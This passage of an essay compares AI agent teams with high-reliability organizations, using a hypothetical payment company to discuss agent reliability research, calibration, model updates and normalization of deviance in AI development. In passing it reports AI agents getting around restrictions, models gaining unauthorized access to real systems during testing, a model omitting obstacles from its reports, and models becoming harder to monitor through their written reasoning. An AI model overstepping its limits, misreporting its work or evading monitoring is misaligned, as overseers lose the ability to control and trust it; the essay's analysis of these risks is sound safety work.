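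Neither having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, nor telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped. This differs from an aircraft carrier, where every sailor shares the duty to stop flight operations. Sailors can see the deck, while a coding agent that never runs the finished program can't see how it behaves. Shared responsibility probably works only when everyone can see what they are responsible for.

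Two other tasks complicate the result. On a program that recommended news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task. On consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. All the models were Anthropic's, and the researchers used the single agent's choices as their standard of good behaviour, a reasonable standard but not the only possible one.

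An owner could apply the finding by giving one agent in the payment service the job of checking that customers pay once and shops receive the money, with power to change anything that prevents this. If that agent runs on the same model as the others, it could miss a mistake they share.

### Recovering from surprises

In commitment to resilience, which is about containing failures once they happen, an agent has an obvious advantage in speed. It can try many repairs in the time a person needs for one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide the broadest measurements of how dependably agents do their work. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide reliability into four parts with 12 measures between them:

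- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when somebody repeats the task
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults and changes around it
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which here means how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times.

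The results for resilience are mixed. Most of the agents coped well with injected faults, such as a tool that stopped responding. They coped less well when their instructions were harmlessly reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". This is odd, because a person who can work around a broken tool seldom fails because of a change in wording.

Consistency remained low. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at one task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. An owner who tests that agent five times before trusting it has a 33% chance of seeing no failures and being wrongly reassured.

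Two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability, and the gains on the research tasks were barely visible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are somewhat out of date, but the finding that accuracy and reliability improve at different speeds is more likely to last.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order each time. The measure is useful to auditors, but reliable organizations need people who vary their steps when conditions change. A payment company, for example, needs consistent results more than consistent steps.

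Varying the method can be dangerous because an agent uses the same skill to get around a broken connection as to get around a restriction. Experienced sailors know from years of practice which rules can bend in an emergency and which never do. An agent needs to get that distinction from its designers, and the Anthropic cases suggest that it does not always follow it. Owners who want improvisation should therefore keep important limits outside the agent's control, such as the cap on how much traffic the payment agent can move in a minute.

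### Handing over to whoever knows more

Agents have some advantages over people in deferring to expertise, because pride and rank should not stop them from handing a problem to someone better qualified. But an agent has to recognize that somebody else knows more, which depends on two abilities that are easy to confuse.

The first is calibration, or whether an agent that states 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that this has improved noticeably in recent models. The second is discrimination, or whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 faults and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to identify the 20 it should hand over. Discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks,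 where some of the newest models did worse.

This result matters for the payment company, which hopes to have engineers take the five hard faults. The agent would need enough discrimination to pick out those five. If its confidence is not a reliable guide, the company can fall back on the rule that agents hand over after ten minutes. Elapsed time is a crude measure of difficulty, but it doesn't depend on how confident the agent is.

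Deference to expertise also depends on people knowing different things, but nine copies of a model with nine job titles have the same training and differ only in what each has read about the case. Xian and colleagues look to the study of human organizations for better ways of dividing work, and describe two designs for medical agents. One assigns a specialist to each branch of medicine and combines their opinions, which helps find the right expert for an unusual patient. The other assigns an agent to each step in a fixed sequence, which makes it easier to trace an error and check that the system followed the rules. The first design would suit an unfamiliar fault in the payment service, and the second would suit a routine refund.

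Their other proposals concern growth and control. A company can add agents, add rounds of discussion between them, give them more memory and practice environments, or give them stronger models and more tools. Each option has drawbacks, and communication grows quickly as agents are added, since nine agents form 36 possible pairs and 18 form 153. They recommend balancing the abilities of individual agents so that the group decides consistently, and weighing controls inside the group against controls from outside.

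Xian and colleagues count a way of organizing agents as an improvement if it raises average performance over a set of tasks. This test works well for routine work but poorly for system accidents, because a design could easily pass by handling 10,000 ordinary faults slightly better, even if it turned one unusual combination of faults into a disaster.

### A crew that changes overnight

The classic reliable organizations understood their technology thoroughly and changed it slowly. Companies that run AI agents can rarely do either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Two months later, GPT-6.2 was reported to leave out obstacles more often. A newer model can improve in some habits and get worse in others, so an owner can't assume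 that it is better at everything.

A model's general ability also does not reveal how it will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues could not have predicted from one of their software tasks that Mythos Preview would have the smallest gap on the other. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better in tests of its behaviour while becoming harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Supervisors often have to infer an agent's reasons from a written account that may be incomplete, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had to infer the water level.

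Aircraft carrier crews changed quickly too, but newcomers joined a few at a time and learned from people already aboard. When the payment company switches to a new model, it replaces every agent on the same day, and what the old agents had learned is lost unless somebody wrote it down.

The company can imitate the Navy by giving the new model a small share of the faults at first and leaving the old one in charge of the rest. It can also test the new model on past faults. If the new model solves all of the last 100, the company can be 95% sure that it would fail on no more than about 3% of faults like them. The test would not show how the model handles faults unlike any in the company's records.

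However, AI can spread lessons faster than any human crew. What a sailor learns from a near miss has to pass from person to person, while a lesson for software can reach every copy at once. F-Secure's experts could write a rule in the morning and protect millions of computers the same day, and OpenAI's added instructions improved the reporting of every agent that received them. If an organization's safety depends mainly on how fast it learns, this advantage could outweigh much of what AI lacks.

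A mistaken lesson can spread as fast as a correct one, and Cloudflare's faulty file spread this way. Scharre's worry about fleets of identical machines applies to what the machines learn as well as to how they start out. F-Secure sometimes released changes in small stages to see whether they worked as expected. Releasing in stages is somewhat slower, but it is the easiest way to protect against teaching every agent the same error.

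### Judging people and AI together

One objection to this comparison is that it examines the AI system instead of the organization that uses it. Research on aircraft carriers did not ask whether the radar was mindful. Salovaara and colleagues argue that people and software at F-Secure were complementary parts of one unit, and that the balance between them shifted from case to case. Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view in *Unsafe at any AUC*, treating safety as a property of the entire system of people, organizations, incentives and technology. On this view, a model's good score is evidence about only one part of that system.

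One health care program chose which patients should get extra help. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. In the United States, less money has been spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. A test of how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

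In 2026, some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' conduct mattered, but the two organizations were both mistaken about a basic fact, and clearer communication between them would probably have prevented the harm.

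The reply is right that the whole organization is the unit to judge, but it leaves open how much people contribute. F-Secure's people had hours to respond, and those interviewed had between seven and 14 years of experience and saw difficult cases every day. An engineer who sees five faults a year and has ten minutes for each can contribute much less. One part can still make the whole organization fail, so as software takes over more of the work, how it reports problems and when it stops matter more.

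### Accepted rule-bending in AI development

If the organization is the unit of analysis, it includes the companies that build the models. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that those companies are prone to the process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan identified behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until they considered it normal, and this didn't require anyone to be reckless or dishonest.

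They identify four mechanisms and look for each one in AI development:

| Mechanism | In past disasters | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's slipping schedule meant that engineers had to prove a launch unsafe | Competition makes a safety test that delays a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from success | Safe flights seemed to prove that damaged seals were acceptable | A release without incident seems to vindicate both the model and its tests |
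| Information that doesn't reach the people who decide | Knowledge of problems at Three Mile Island stayed in separate places | Safety researchers' findings may not affect decisions about release |
| Weakening of outside oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

As the third row shows, a company can complete every required test and still drift, because the tests themselves have come to define what is acceptable. Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more rules would help much. They recommend safety teams that do not report to the managers responsible for release dates, written answers to every safety objection, outside evaluators that developers do not fund, and an anonymous, no-fault incident-reporting system like the one pilots use. They also recommend that, before each release,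 staff imagine it has ended in disaster and write down how that could have happened.

The argument is strongest on oversight, because companies set most of their own standards, and weakest on how likely a disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters with unusually full records, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many organizations must have relaxed a rule, suffered no harm and been right to relax it. An outside inspector could distinguish justified changes from drift by recording each change to a company's safety limits and checking whether it followed new evidence or only a deadline.

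Some researchers want AI safety research itself to adopt the habits of reliable organizations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes public audits and critics from outside the field, and takes preoccupation with failure as a model. Kroll and colleagues warn that checks can become empty rituals, and they want companies to reward "curmudgeons", meaning staff who habitually look for what is wrong. These proposals complement each other, since an audit catches few problems if everyone involved hopes to pass it.

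Drift in the company that develops a model can also affect the agents that run on it. If developers get used to models that finish a task by going around a limit, they may stop counting such cases as failures, and the next model's training and tests will reflect the lower standard. Every customer's agents would then behave this way without the customer having chosen it. A payment company has little power to prevent this, but it can keep its own list of actions that an agent must never take, test every new model against it, and avoid shortening the list just because the last model did no harm.
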